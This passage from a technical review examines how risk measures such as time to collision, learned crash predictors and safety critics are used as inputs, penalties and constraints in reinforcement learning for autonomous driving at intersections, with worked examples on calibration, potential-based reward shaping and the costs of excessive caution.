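or zero if this is negative. At constant speed, the cars in the worked example have an overlap of 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6 s, which is their predicted PET with the sign reversed. In the near miss, where the other car starts at 40 m, the overlap is zero, just as it would be on an empty road. An agent that received only this number could not distinguish the two, but Fan and colleagues' agent also receives distances and speeds.

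If the network already receives exact positions and speeds, a measure such as time to collision (TTC) adds no new information and only spares the network from learning the calculation. With a coarse grid, TTC does add information, because TTC and speed together indicate where a car is within its cell. Isele and colleagues added TTC to the inputs of an agent that could accelerate, brake or hold its speed, because this agent performed considerably worse than one that only chose when to go. With TTC and more training, its performance came closer to that of the simpler agent, but because they changed both at once, it is unclear how much TTC contributed.

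When designers put a measure into both the observation and the reward, it is hard to tell which use makes the difference. *Visual risk aware decision making method for autonomous driving* uses a risk field covering lane lines and obstacles in both, and reports safer driving in CARLA. Testing agents with the risk field in only one of the two places would show which use matters more.

TTC is often infinite, so a network can't use it directly as an input. The designer can cap it or supply its inverse, which is 0.4 per second at the start of the worked example and zero when the forecast contains no collision. A threat measure used as an input also has to be accurate on the road, because errors in it directly affect the car's decisions. If the measure is used only to calculate a penalty during training, a simulator can compute it from perfect data, and the car doesn't need it afterwards.

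### Lanes the ego cannot see

Isele and colleagues also tested left turns across two lanes with objects blocking the view. They marked the hidden cells in the grid and left out any cars in them. The other cars never braked for the ego car, so missing one was likely to cause a crash. The reward had no risk term. Its values were the same as those in the reward that Knox and colleagues examined for intersections with blocked views.

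Three learned agents had different sets of actions. One could only wait or go, one could also creep forward slowly, and one could accelerate, brake or hold its speed throughout. The table also includes a hand-written rule that crept forward and then waited for a sufficient time to collision (TTC).

| Share of trips with a collision | 30 m obstacle | 60 m obstacle | 90 m obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
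| Wait or go | 29.2% | 36.7% | 27.9% |
| Accelerate, brake or hold speed | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Wait, creep or go | 7.1% | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| TTC rule with creeping | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent that could only wait or go observed which cells were hidden, but waiting did not improve its view. Isele and colleagues gave the rule a large enough safety margin to avoid all collisions, but it ran out of time on 12% to 17% of trips. It took about 29 s on average, while the agent that could creep took 12 to 16 s.

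Creeping helps so much because a small move forward can reveal much more of the crossing lane. Suppose the corner of a building is 8 m to the side of the ego's path and 6 m before the centre of the crossing lane. If the ego's sensor is x metres before the centre of that lane, the ego can see 8x/(x − 6) metres along it. This distance is 20 m when x is 10 m, 32 m at 8 m and 56 m at 7 m, so most of the improvement comes in the last metre or two.

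Kamran and colleagues represent a hidden lane by adding the imagined car from their worst-case forecast to the observation. The imagined car is encoded in the same form as a real one, so the network needs no separate input for occlusion. As the ego vehicle creeps forward, the imagined car moves back.

In the building example, the conflict zone starts 3 m before the centre of each lane. With a limit of 50 km/h, the imagined car is 29 m from the zone and arrives after 2.1 s when x is 8 m. When x is 7 m, the car is 53 m away and arrives after 3.8 s. If the sensor is 2 m behind the front bumper, the ego at x = 7 m is 2 m from the zone and has to travel 13 m to clear it, which takes 3.6 s from rest at 2 m/s². At x = 8 m, it would need 3.7 s to clear the zone but have only 2.1 s before the car arrives. Creeping forward one metre therefore makes the crossing just possible even if there is a car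 behind the building.

The imagined car is the same for a busy road and a driveway that one car uses per day, and it covers only drivers who obey the speed limit. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) replaces this fixed assumption with a learned forecast of how risky each part of the lanes ahead will be at several future times. In the paper's examples, the map marks danger from cars that could turn left across the ego vehicle's path or emerge from side roads. A learned map can adjust to the location, but it can also underestimate a danger that was rare in its training data, whereas the fixed method always assumes a car is there.

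### A predictor trained on crashes

A designer can train a network to recognize what usually comes before a crash instead of choosing a formula for danger. Dong and Guo's risk predictor receives the state (98 numbers) and the agent's chosen acceleration for each of the ten most recent steps of a trip. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which becomes part of the reward.

The predictor is a transformer, a type of network that uses attention to weight each part of a sequence. Recent steps usually matter more for predicting a crash, so Dong and Guo add a bias to the attention scores. The bias is 0 for the latest step and falls by 0.2 with each earlier step, reaching −1.8 for the oldest. The network then turns the scores into weights with an exponential function. If all ten steps had equal scores before the bias was added, the bias would change their weights from 10% each to 21% for the latest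 step and 3.5% for the oldest.

Dong and Guo tested the effect by taking one potentially dangerous situation and changing only the last action, from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s². With the bias, the predicted risk fell from 0.99 to 0.29. With ordinary attention, it barely changed, from 0.042 to 0.039, so a reward based on that predictor would give the agent almost no reason to brake. The test measures sensitivity, but it does not show which of these scores is closest to the real risk.

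Each training example is labeled 1 if the trip ended in a collision and 0 if the car reached its destination, regardless of who caused the crash or when the danger began. In the printed algorithm, the example is the last ten-step sequence of the trip. Safe examples would then come from cars that have just arrived, although the predictor has to rate cars still approaching the junction.

The labels also mix crashes with stops inside the junction, because both counted as collisions during training. The collision rate was about 3% at the end of training and about 0.1% in the tests, which did not count such stops. The agent's exploration during training can also cause extra crashes, but many of the late "collisions" were probably cars that had stopped.

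### Why the score is not a probability

Crashes are rare once the agent drives reasonably well, so a predictor trained on ordinary samples could achieve low error by always predicting a score near zero. Dong and Guo avoid this with balanced sampling. They store crashes and safe trips in separate buffers and draw half of each training batch from each buffer.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, and a certain driving pattern appears in half of the trips that crash and 5% of safe trips. Among 100,000 trips, the pattern appears in 50 of the 100 crashes and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe trips, so the probability of a crash after this pattern is 50/5,045, or about 1%. If the training data are balanced to contain equal numbers of crashes and safe trips, the best predictor would instead give the pattern a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

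A predictor is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases with a score of 0.1 end in a crash. If balanced sampling is the only reason for the mismatch, a simple formula corrects it:

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × q/(1 − q)

Here, s is the score, p is the actual probability of a crash, and q is the share of all trips that end in a crash. The table applies the formula to Dong and Guo's two scores and to 0.5, using their approximate collision rates at the end of training and in testing.

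| Score | Probability if 3% of trips end in a crash | Probability if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 75% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.29 | 1.2% | 0.04% |

Balanced sampling keeps the order of the scores, so the predictor can still show which of two actions is riskier. But a reward also has to weigh risk against progress, which depends on the size of the scores. With a crash rate of 0.1%, a score of 0.99 is 11 times the actual probability, and a score of 0.29 is about 700 times the actual probability. No single weight on the risk term can correct both, so small risks count far too much compared with large ones unless the designer first converts the scores to actual probabilities.

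Balanced sampling can make every score far too high without changing the AUROC, a common measure of how well a predictor ranks cases. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score does get worse when the scores are too high, because it is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 or 0.

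Giving rare crashes a larger weight in training has the same effect as sampling them more often. With a weight of 100, a predictor trained on crash labels would give a 1% crash risk a score of about 0.5. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing autonomous vehicles, gives crashes a large weight in its risk estimator. It also adds a shaping term to speed up learning, and this term shifts the estimate by a known amount. Adding the term back undoes that shift, but the weighting needs a separate correction.

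Calibration also matters when a score triggers an intervention. *SARAD* (2026) fine-tunes a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to predict whether a driving decision will lead to a collision, and overrides the decision when the score exceeds a threshold. If such a model were trained on equal numbers of collisions and safe outcomes, a threshold of 0.5 would override every action with a crash risk above the average, which could be 0.1% or less.

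### Dong and Guo's results

Dong and Guo first compared their full method with two others over 1,500 test rounds in SUMO, a traffic simulator. One was an earlier learned method by Dawei Wang and colleagues, in which cars choose to stop or go and a rule resolves conflicts. The other let cars enter in the order they arrived.

| Method | Collision rate | Average wait | Average queue |
|---|---|---|---|
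| First come, first served | 0% | 199.3 s | 8.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.19% | 61.6 s | 6.4 |
| Dong and Guo | 0.10% | 50.8 s | 4.6 |

The new method had about half as many collisions as the earlier learned one and shorter waits. The simple rule had no collisions, but cars waited almost four times as long. The two learned methods also differ in their actions, rewards and training, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to the predictor alone.

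Dong and Guo ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. The collision rate was 0.061% with the full method, 0.068% without the predictor and 0.076% with a predictor that used ordinary attention. The predictor with ordinary attention did slightly worse than no predictor, which fits its failure to respond to braking.

These differences are too small to support a conclusion. The gap between 0.061% and 0.068% is one collision per 14,000 cars, and establishing it at two standard errors would require about a million cars per agent. Dong and Guo averaged over three sets of random seeds, with 1,000 simulated steps each. Even if a car cleared the junction at every step, three runs would include only 3,000 cars and about two collisions per agent.

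The effect on waiting is larger. The ablation table lists queues of 21 to 32 cars and waits of 3 to 4 s, while the main comparison has short queues and long waits, so the ablation's two column headings are probably swapped. If they are, the predictor reduced the average wait by a third, from 31.7 to 21.1 s.

The reward formula contains another puzzle. As printed, it is

r = r_eff + 3 × r_risk + 10 × r_safe

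where r_eff rewards efficiency, r_risk is the predictor's score and r_safe is described as the collision penalty. A higher score means more danger, so with a plus sign the agent earns up to 3 points per step for being in danger. The text describes the term as guidance towards safety, which suggests a misprint. The online record of Dong and Guo's paper lists only the original version, submitted on October 14, 2025. The code they released with the paper would be the place to settle which sign they used in training. The shorter waits do not settle it, because an agent that earns points for risk would also enter the junction sooner.

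The sign of the risk term may have had little effect on the results because r_safe is much larger. As printed, r_safe equals the acceleration divided by its maximum when there is no conflict, and the negative of that ratio when there is one, rather than a fixed penalty. Switching from full acceleration to full braking changes r_safe by 2, or 20 points after weighting. In the test situation with scores of 0.99 and 0.29, the same switch changes the risk term by only 2.1 points, so the risk term could not outweigh r_safe in a single step with either sign.

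### Learning from its own crashes

A predictor like Dong and Guo's learns from the crashes of the agent it guides. The probability that a situation ends in a crash depends on what the agent does next, so the correct score changes as the agent improves. Early in training, approaching at 10 m/s with 20 m left often ends in a crash because the agent acts almost at random. Later, the agent brakes in time and the same approach is much safer, but the predictor overstates the danger until it has learned from the agent's new behavior.

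The two buffers, which hold 10,000 sequences each, make this delay longer. When 3% of trips end in a crash, collecting 10,000 safe examples takes about 10,300 trips, but collecting 10,000 crashes takes about 333,000. If the buffers discard their oldest entries when full, the crash examples go back about 32 times as far and may include the agent's first random attempts. The predictor can then achieve a low error partly by distinguishing old driving from new driving. It would give a smooth approach a low danger score, even just before a crash, because the recent safe examples show the current agent driving smoothly.

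Old scores can also remain in the data the agent learns from. Dong and Guo's algorithm calculates the risk reward at each step and stores it with the transition in a buffer that holds up to a million transitions. When the agent later learns from a stored transition, it uses a score from an earlier version of the predictor. Recalculating the score each time the agent uses a transition would avoid this but would require more computation.

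If the predictor underestimates a danger, the agent enters such situations and crashes, which produces the data needed to correct the estimate. An overestimate can persist when the score is used as a penalty, because the agent may avoid the situation and never collect the safe trips that would show the error. A designer can check for overestimates in simulation by letting a fixed version of the agent drive without the penalty and comparing the scores with how often it crashes.

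Another option is to detect when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this at unsignalized intersections with an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement measures the policy's uncertainty. The paper reports better results than other safety-focused learning methods, including in situations unlike those in training. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data, but networks trained on the same outdated crashes may all give the same wrong answer.

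### Forecasting motion instead of crashes

Rare and outdated labels are less of a problem if the network predicts what other road users will do. Fan and colleagues' predictor can learn without crashes from every human-driven car it observes, because the label is whether the car has entered the junction one second later. The labels do not become scarce as the policy gets safer, although they still depend somewhat on the policy because human drivers respond to how the automated cars behave.

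Trajectory prediction forecasts the paths of surrounding road users, so the planner can calculate TTC or another threat measure from these paths instead of assuming constant speed. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) tested its planner on scenarios from a large set of recorded traffic. The planner became less safe and less accurate when the learned forecasts were replaced with a model in which every vehicle keeps its speed and turning rate.

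At an intersection, the forecast must also account for how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses game theory to model drivers as players who respond to each other. In one scenario, the full method collided in 6.0% of the last 200 training episodes. Without the game-theoretic part, the rate was about 5 percentage points higher. Both rates come from training, when the agent may still be exploring.

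Good forecasts do not guarantee that the policy uses them in time. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the internal activity of driving networks with probes, simple models trained to read out what a network represents. Shortly before a collision, the networks used information about surrounding vehicles but did not give the relevant vehicle enough emphasis early enough to avoid the crash. One network, trained to imitate recorded driving, also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, although this should have made its task easier. The network had probably come to depend on the presence of other vehicles, because the recordings mostly show traffic with many of them.

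World models forecast how the whole scene will develop, including the effect of the ego vehicle's own actions. *EponaX* (2026) describes models that both forecast the scene and choose actions, and tests them on a real car. One test compares a fixed forecast horizon of 1 s with two variable ones and counts how often the safety driver had to intervene. Each version drove a single lap of about 20 km, and the traffic varied from lap to lap. A difference of one or two interventions could therefore come from the traffic, so a test this small can reveal only large effects of the horizon.

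## How a risk penalty can distort driving

A risk penalty lowers the agent's score when measured danger rises. But measured danger is only a proxy for the harm the designer wants to prevent, and an agent that maximizes its score will reduce measured danger in whatever way loses the fewest points. One way is to brake earlier. The agent that Abouelazm and colleagues trained in 2025 also moved sideways, and ran off the road more often as a result. An agent can reduce measured danger the most by never entering the junction.

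### The case against shaping

Knox and colleagues, whose preference tests exposed collision penalties that were too small, also criticize rewards that steer an agent towards supposedly good behaviour. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Arriving and crashing are outcomes, whereas keeping a long distance from other cars is a way to achieve an outcome. Rewarding that distance is reward shaping, which adds guidance to the rewards that define the goal.

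Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and found that 13 used reward shaping. The rewards encouraged cars to keep to the lane centre, overtake, stay in lane, steer straight or keep away from other vehicles. Each of these is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that shaping can look like a success because the agent learns faster, even though the changed reward has lowered the best performance it can reach.

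Of the 13 papers, eight were examined in detail, and none of those stated which rewards expressed the goal and which were meant to guide learning. Most also evaluated their agents by measures other than the reward, which makes it hard to tell whether bad driving came from poor learning or from the reward itself.

Designers often choose the weights by training an agent, watching it drive and adjusting the reward. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), which penalizes low TTC at an intersection, also set its weights through repeated training runs. Weights chosen this way may suit only the learning method and training length used during tuning.

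### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

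[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Shaping therefore shifts the score of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

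Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, potential-based additions are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example from an experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 m in radius. With a potential-based reward, it would have lost on one half of each circle what it gained on the other.

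### A safe crossing that scores less than waiting

Suppose crossing a junction earns 1 point, and the ego vehicle passes through four steps, each with a risk of 0.5, as it crosses. Waiting at the line has no risk and earns nothing, and rewards are not discounted. A plain penalty deducts the risk at every step. In the potential-based version, the designer sets Φ to the negative of the risk, so the agent loses points only when risk rises and gets them back when it falls.

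| Event | Plain penalty | Potential-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First risky step | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second risky step | −0.5 | 0 |
| Third risky step | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fourth risky step | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reaching the other side | +1 | +1 + 0.5 |
| Total for crossing | −1 | 1 |
| Total for waiting | 0 | 0 |

With the plain penalty, the best policy is to wait forever, even if no crossing ever ends in a crash. The potential-based version restores the value of crossing to 1. (Without discounting, the theorem requires every attempt to end eventually, so "forever" here means until a time limit.)

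The agent still gets a warning as soon as it enters danger, which can speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent makes the same updates if it starts with the potential built into its Q-values instead of receiving these extra rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess that experience corrects. According to Klassen, the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the agent would then have little left to learn. Risk alone can be a poor guess of that value. In the example, an agent partway across can still expect to earn 1 point, just as it could at the line, but the potential makes the crossing look worse than waiting.

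The guarantee also means that a potential-based risk penalty cannot correct a badly chosen reward. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward gives 1 point for arriving and −0.75 for a crash that ends the trip, so driving and waiting have the same expected reward when the chance of a crash is 57%. Adding the penalty does not change this figure. The final state must have a potential of zero even after a crash, so the agent regains at impact whatever reward it lost as the danger grew.

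A plain penalty that deducts 0.9 points in total from every crossing, crashed or not, lowers the break-even crash rate to about 6%. But the weight must be set precisely, because with a 1-point deduction the agent gains nothing by crossing even if it never crashes. Raising the collision penalty from 0.75 to 16.5 also gives a break-even rate of about 6%, and a safe crossing still earns the full point.

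Kamran et al. and Abouelazm et al. tested plain risk penalties. Xu and Alrifaee's barrier penalty is closer to a potential because it depends on how the margin between two cars changes, but the agent gets nothing back when the cars move apart.

### When a close pass is itself a harm

A designer may want a risk penalty to change the best policy when avoiding risk is part of the true goal. Passing 20 cm in front of another car can frighten people and force the other driver to brake, even without contact. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) agree that risky driving causes passengers discomfort, and leave this discomfort out of their comfort term only because their risk term already covers it.

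Knox and colleagues explain that trading one true goal against another can improve the overall result. For instance, if fuel use and collisions are weighted correctly, saving fuel will hardly ever cause a crash, because a crash is so much worse than the fuel saved is good. But an agent that pursues a shaping reward can make the overall result worse.

The weight then has to reflect how bad a close pass is, rather than which value makes training work. Suppose a designer considers 1,000 close passes as bad as one crash, and the agent loses 16.5 points for a crash. It should then lose 0.0165 points for each close pass. The plain penalty in the example deducts 2 points per crossing, about 120 times as much.

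Lian and colleagues multiply the probability of a collision by its harm, as in a calculation of expected harm. Their reward also contains a separate collision penalty, so it counts some of the same harm twice. Adding up the risk at every step can count it many more times. If a 10% chance of one collision persists for ten steps, the penalties add up to the full harm of the collision. To avoid this, the probability would have to refer only to a crash within the current step.

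### What excessive caution costs

An agent with a heavy risk penalty may accept only very long gaps in traffic, and waiting times grow quickly with the gap it requires. Suppose cars on the crossing road arrive at random, one every m seconds on average, and the ego enters only if the next car is at least g seconds away. Its average wait is

m(e^(g/m) − 1) − g

When one car passes every 6 s on average, the average wait is 4.3 s for a required gap of 6 s, 11.9 s for 9 s and 26.3 s for 12 s. If only one waiting car enters per gap and a new one joins the queue every 20 s, a required gap of 6 s is short enough to keep the queue from growing indefinitely, because gaps that long come about every 16 s. With a required gap of 9 s, the queue keeps growing because gaps that long come only about every 27 s.

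Leng and colleagues call a simulated car "frozen" if it neither crashes nor arrives within 25 s. In left turns, the frozen rate rose from 0.4% with their basic method to 1.6% with a distance penalty and 2.6% with a separate estimate of risk. There was no such rise when cars went straight or turned right.

An unnecessary stop can also cause a rear-end crash. Suppose another car follows 10 m behind the ego vehicle, both drive at 10 m/s, and the following driver reacts after 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the other car hits it at 5 m/s. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², the other driver stops in time. A risk penalty that covers only crossing traffic does not favor the gentler stop. Crash records are needed to determine how often human drivers hit autonomous vehicles from behind.

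Designers sometimes add a second penalty to keep the car moving. Lian and colleagues deduct points when the car drives below a certain speed, and Rowe and colleagues include a small penalty for every time step. If such a penalty is too large, it can again make crashing score higher than waiting.

Before adding one, a designer can check why the car is waiting. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the score of an undesirable drive with that of the same drive, changed only enough to remove the undesirable behavior. If a stuck car would have scored higher by crossing, it has not learned its task well enough. If it would have scored lower, as under the plain penalty in the example, the reward is flawed.

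### Experiments that vary the caution

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to drive in many styles. At the start of each training episode, they randomized every simulated car's reward settings, such as the size of its collision penalty, and gave those settings to the network as input. After training, they could change how a car drove by changing this input. They started from a "normal" profile and changed one setting at a time in 1,000 busy scenes based on recorded traffic. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs.

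| Change to the normal profile | Collisions the car caused | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s |
| TTC penalty switched off | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s |
| Fixed part of the collision penalty cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s |
| Speed limit halved to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s |

The time-to-collision (TTC) penalty and the larger collision penalty reduced collisions by about the same amount, but the TTC penalty slowed the car more than three times as much. Halving the speed limit made the car far slower with almost no gain in safety. The collision rates of 3.7% and 4.8% represent only 37 and 48 crashes, so the difference could be due to chance. The TTC penalty also applies only to the vehicle ahead, so the experiment does not test a penalty for crossing traffic.

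That penalty is large compared with the other rewards. The agent loses 0.1 points every 0.1 s while TTC is below the threshold, and earns 1 point for reaching its goal. Ignoring discounting, one second below the threshold cancels the reward for reaching the goal. The "cautious" profile has a threshold of 8 s, and a car's TTC is already below that when it is 15 m behind another car and closing at only 2 m/s.

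The cautious car caused collisions about as rarely as the normal one, but it drove less smoothly, partly because it kept adjusting its speed to maintain a wide gap. Several settings differ between the two profiles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the TTC threshold. In one scene, a cautious car stood at the entrance to an intersection for the whole run, which reduced its reward very little. The human driver in the original recording drove straight in and crossed.

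Distelzweig and colleagues also tested how other planners performed when the traffic around them was aggressive, normal or cautious. The table gives the share of scenes in which the tested planner caused a collision.

| Tested planner | Aggressive traffic | Normal traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule | 6.9% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| Rule-based planner | 3.4% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
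| Reinforcement learning | 3.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 17.9% | 22.9% | 35.7% |
| Rule-based planner with learned fallback | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

All five planners caused the most collisions and reached their goals least often in cautious traffic. The model trained to imitate human drivers caused twice as many collisions among cautious cars as among aggressive ones, which suggests that it did not account for how much cautious cars yield. The scoring counts driving into a stationary car as the tested planner's fault, but the figures do not show how many collisions were of this kind. Caution that protects one car may therefore endanger the cars around it, and a penalty on that car's own risk does not include this danger.

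More weight on safety did not always help in experiments on other tasks either. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a controller to recover from a skid and avoid obstacles. The controller's success rate was 81.8% with a safety weight of 0.8 and lower with 1.2, probably because it became too cautious. Halving the weight on progress also lowered the success rate. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) compared rewards learned from people's preferences in a racing task. An agent with a collision weight of 2.4 drove much more conservatively than one with the default of 0.5 and placed significantly worse.

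*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), which is not about driving, varied the weight of a predicted-risk penalty from 0 to 0.85. Weights between 0.05 and 0.20 gave some of the best compromises between performance and safety. Results did not steadily improve or worsen as the weight increased, partly because a separate filter also blocked risky actions.

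A designer can also choose the weight after training. Rowe and colleagues trained a policy over a range of reward weights, much as Distelzweig and colleagues did, and then selected a "careful-driver" setting. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) produces a set of truck-driving policies along a Pareto front, where no policy can improve on one goal without getting worse on another. An operator can then see how much speed they would give up for each gain in another goal before choosing a policy.

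Safety and speed do not always conflict. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored recorded moments of autonomous driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with others. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were on the Pareto front, and on average these scored higher than the rest on all three. The difference may overstate the room for improvement, because it is easier for a car to score well on all three on a quiet road than at a busy junction.

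### Drivers who exploit a car that always yields

Human drivers may learn that a cautious car will give way. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) raises the concern that pedestrians and human drivers could dominate the road at the expense of cars built to avoid accidents. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how researchers model such encounters at intersections as a game of chicken, in which each driver either yields or goes.

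Suppose a human driver values going first at 1 point, going second at 0.5, a standoff in which both wait at 0, and a crash at −10. If the ego vehicle goes with probability q, going is worth (1 − q) − 10q to the human driver and yielding is worth 0.5q, so going is better when q is below about 9%. A driver who knows that the ego vehicle always yields should therefore always go, but a 10% chance that it will go is enough to make yielding the better choice. A designer cannot simply make the ego vehicle unpredictable, however, because a vehicle that sometimes goes regardless of what the human driver does will sometimes crash.

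*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses the term "bullies" for aggressive drivers who force cautious cars to give up their right of way. It proposes a game-theoretic form of punishment as a deterrent and reports that this worked in an experiment with human participants. It also notes that some manoeuvres require assertiveness. To join a busy highway, for example, a driver has to edge the car's nose out and get others to slow down.

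Some researchers call this kind of assertive driving "proactive", a third meaning of the word, besides an early training signal and early avoidance of danger. *Towards Proactive-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2024) studies turns across oncoming traffic where it is unclear who has priority. The car probes by moving forward a little, watching how the other driver responds and updating its decision. The method combines reinforcement learning with knowledge of how skilled human drivers handle such turns, and the researchers report that it settles the encounter sooner. The car probes less often against aggressive drivers and is more likely to complete its turn first against cautious ones. It also behaves differently when priority is clear.

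A risk penalty can discourage a car from edging forward, depending on what the penalty measures. Kamran and colleagues' formula doesn't penalise a car for edging forward as long as it can still stop before the line, but Abouelazm and colleagues' time-to-collision (TTC) penalty can lower the same car's reward even though it can still give way.

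## Risk as a limit on the policy or on each action

With a risk penalty, the designer must decide how much danger to accept for a given amount of progress. Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on danger, such as one crash in 10,000 crossings, and let the agent maximize its reward within that limit. Constrained reinforcement learning limits the danger a policy causes on average, while a safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out.

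### A limit in place of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost at each step as well as a reward. If J_R is the expected discounted sum of a policy's rewards and J_C that of its costs, the task is to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where d is the limit. A common method turns this back into a single score:

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ works like the weight of a penalty, but the designer does not choose it. After each batch of driving, the training program updates it:

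λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it.

Suppose an agent can drive boldly, scoring 0.9 points per trip and crashing on 1% of trips, or cautiously, scoring 0.6 points and crashing on 0.1%. The limit is 0.5%, and training subtracts λ times the crash rate from the average score. Bold driving comes out ahead as long as λ is below 0.3/0.009, or about 33. Since bold driving exceeds the limit, λ rises past 33 and the agent switches to cautious driving. Cautious driving is well within the limit, so λ falls back below 33 and the agent returns to bold driving.

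Li, Wu and He (2024), in *Act Better by Timing*, describe such oscillation as a known weakness of Lagrangian methods. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduces it by adjusting λ according to the current violation, the total violation so far and the trend in the violation.

In this example, driving boldly on four trips in nine meets the limit exactly, because the cautious trips make up for the bold ones. A limit on the average therefore permits dangerous driving in some situations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for limits that hold at every step instead. One way to do this, described by Li and colleagues (2026), is to learn a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, so that safe driving on an empty road cannot offset a risky approach to a junction.

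### What a safety critic learns

To apply a limit to single states or actions, the agent needs an estimate of the cost that will follow. A safety critic is a network that provides this estimate, kept apart from the critic for reward. It learns from the same kind of recursion as Q:

Q_c(s, a) = c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the current step. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the sum of future costs is γᵏ when the car crashes after k steps and zero when it does not. Q_c is then the probability of a crash, with later crashes discounted. With γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 s, the certain crash in the worked example has a Q_c of 0.07 at the start, so it would not yet exceed a limit of 0.1.

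Such a critic is a threat measure that can warn of danger well before contact. But its labels exist only after a crash, so it needs crashes to learn, just like an agent with a collision-only penalty. The multiplier λ also depends on crashes. If the limit is one crash in 10,000 crossings and the policy exactly meets it, most batches of 1,000 crossings contain no crash, and λ falls after each of them. In a batch with one crash, the measured rate is ten times the limit. To be 95% confident that a policy meets the limit, a designer would need about 30,000 crossings without a crash.

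A constraint alone therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare crashes. The cost function also has to penalize danger that doesn't end in a crash.

### Correcting an action until the critic accepts it

Leng and colleagues use such a cost. At each step, their program predicts the ego's path with a model of its dynamics, and the paths of other cars by holding their speed and turning rate constant. It enlarges the vehicles' outlines by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 to allow for errors, and adds to the cost for each predicted moment when the ego overlaps another car. The cost rises with the ego's speed. The program then divides the total by the number of other cars, so the danger from any one car counts for less when there are more of them.

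Two safety critics learn to predict this cost, and the agent uses the higher estimate. If the critics estimate 0.03 and 0.08, the action exceeds the limit of 0.05. Using the higher estimate makes the agent less likely to miss a danger but causes more false alarms. The cost measures predicted overlap, so a limit of 0.05 does not mean a 5% crash probability.

During training, a multiplier penalizes the policy for actions whose risk, as estimated by the critics (Q_c), exceeds the limit d. As printed, the formula counts only the excess, max(0, Q_c − d), so safe situations cannot offset dangerous ones, and the multiplier can never fall as it can in the standard method.

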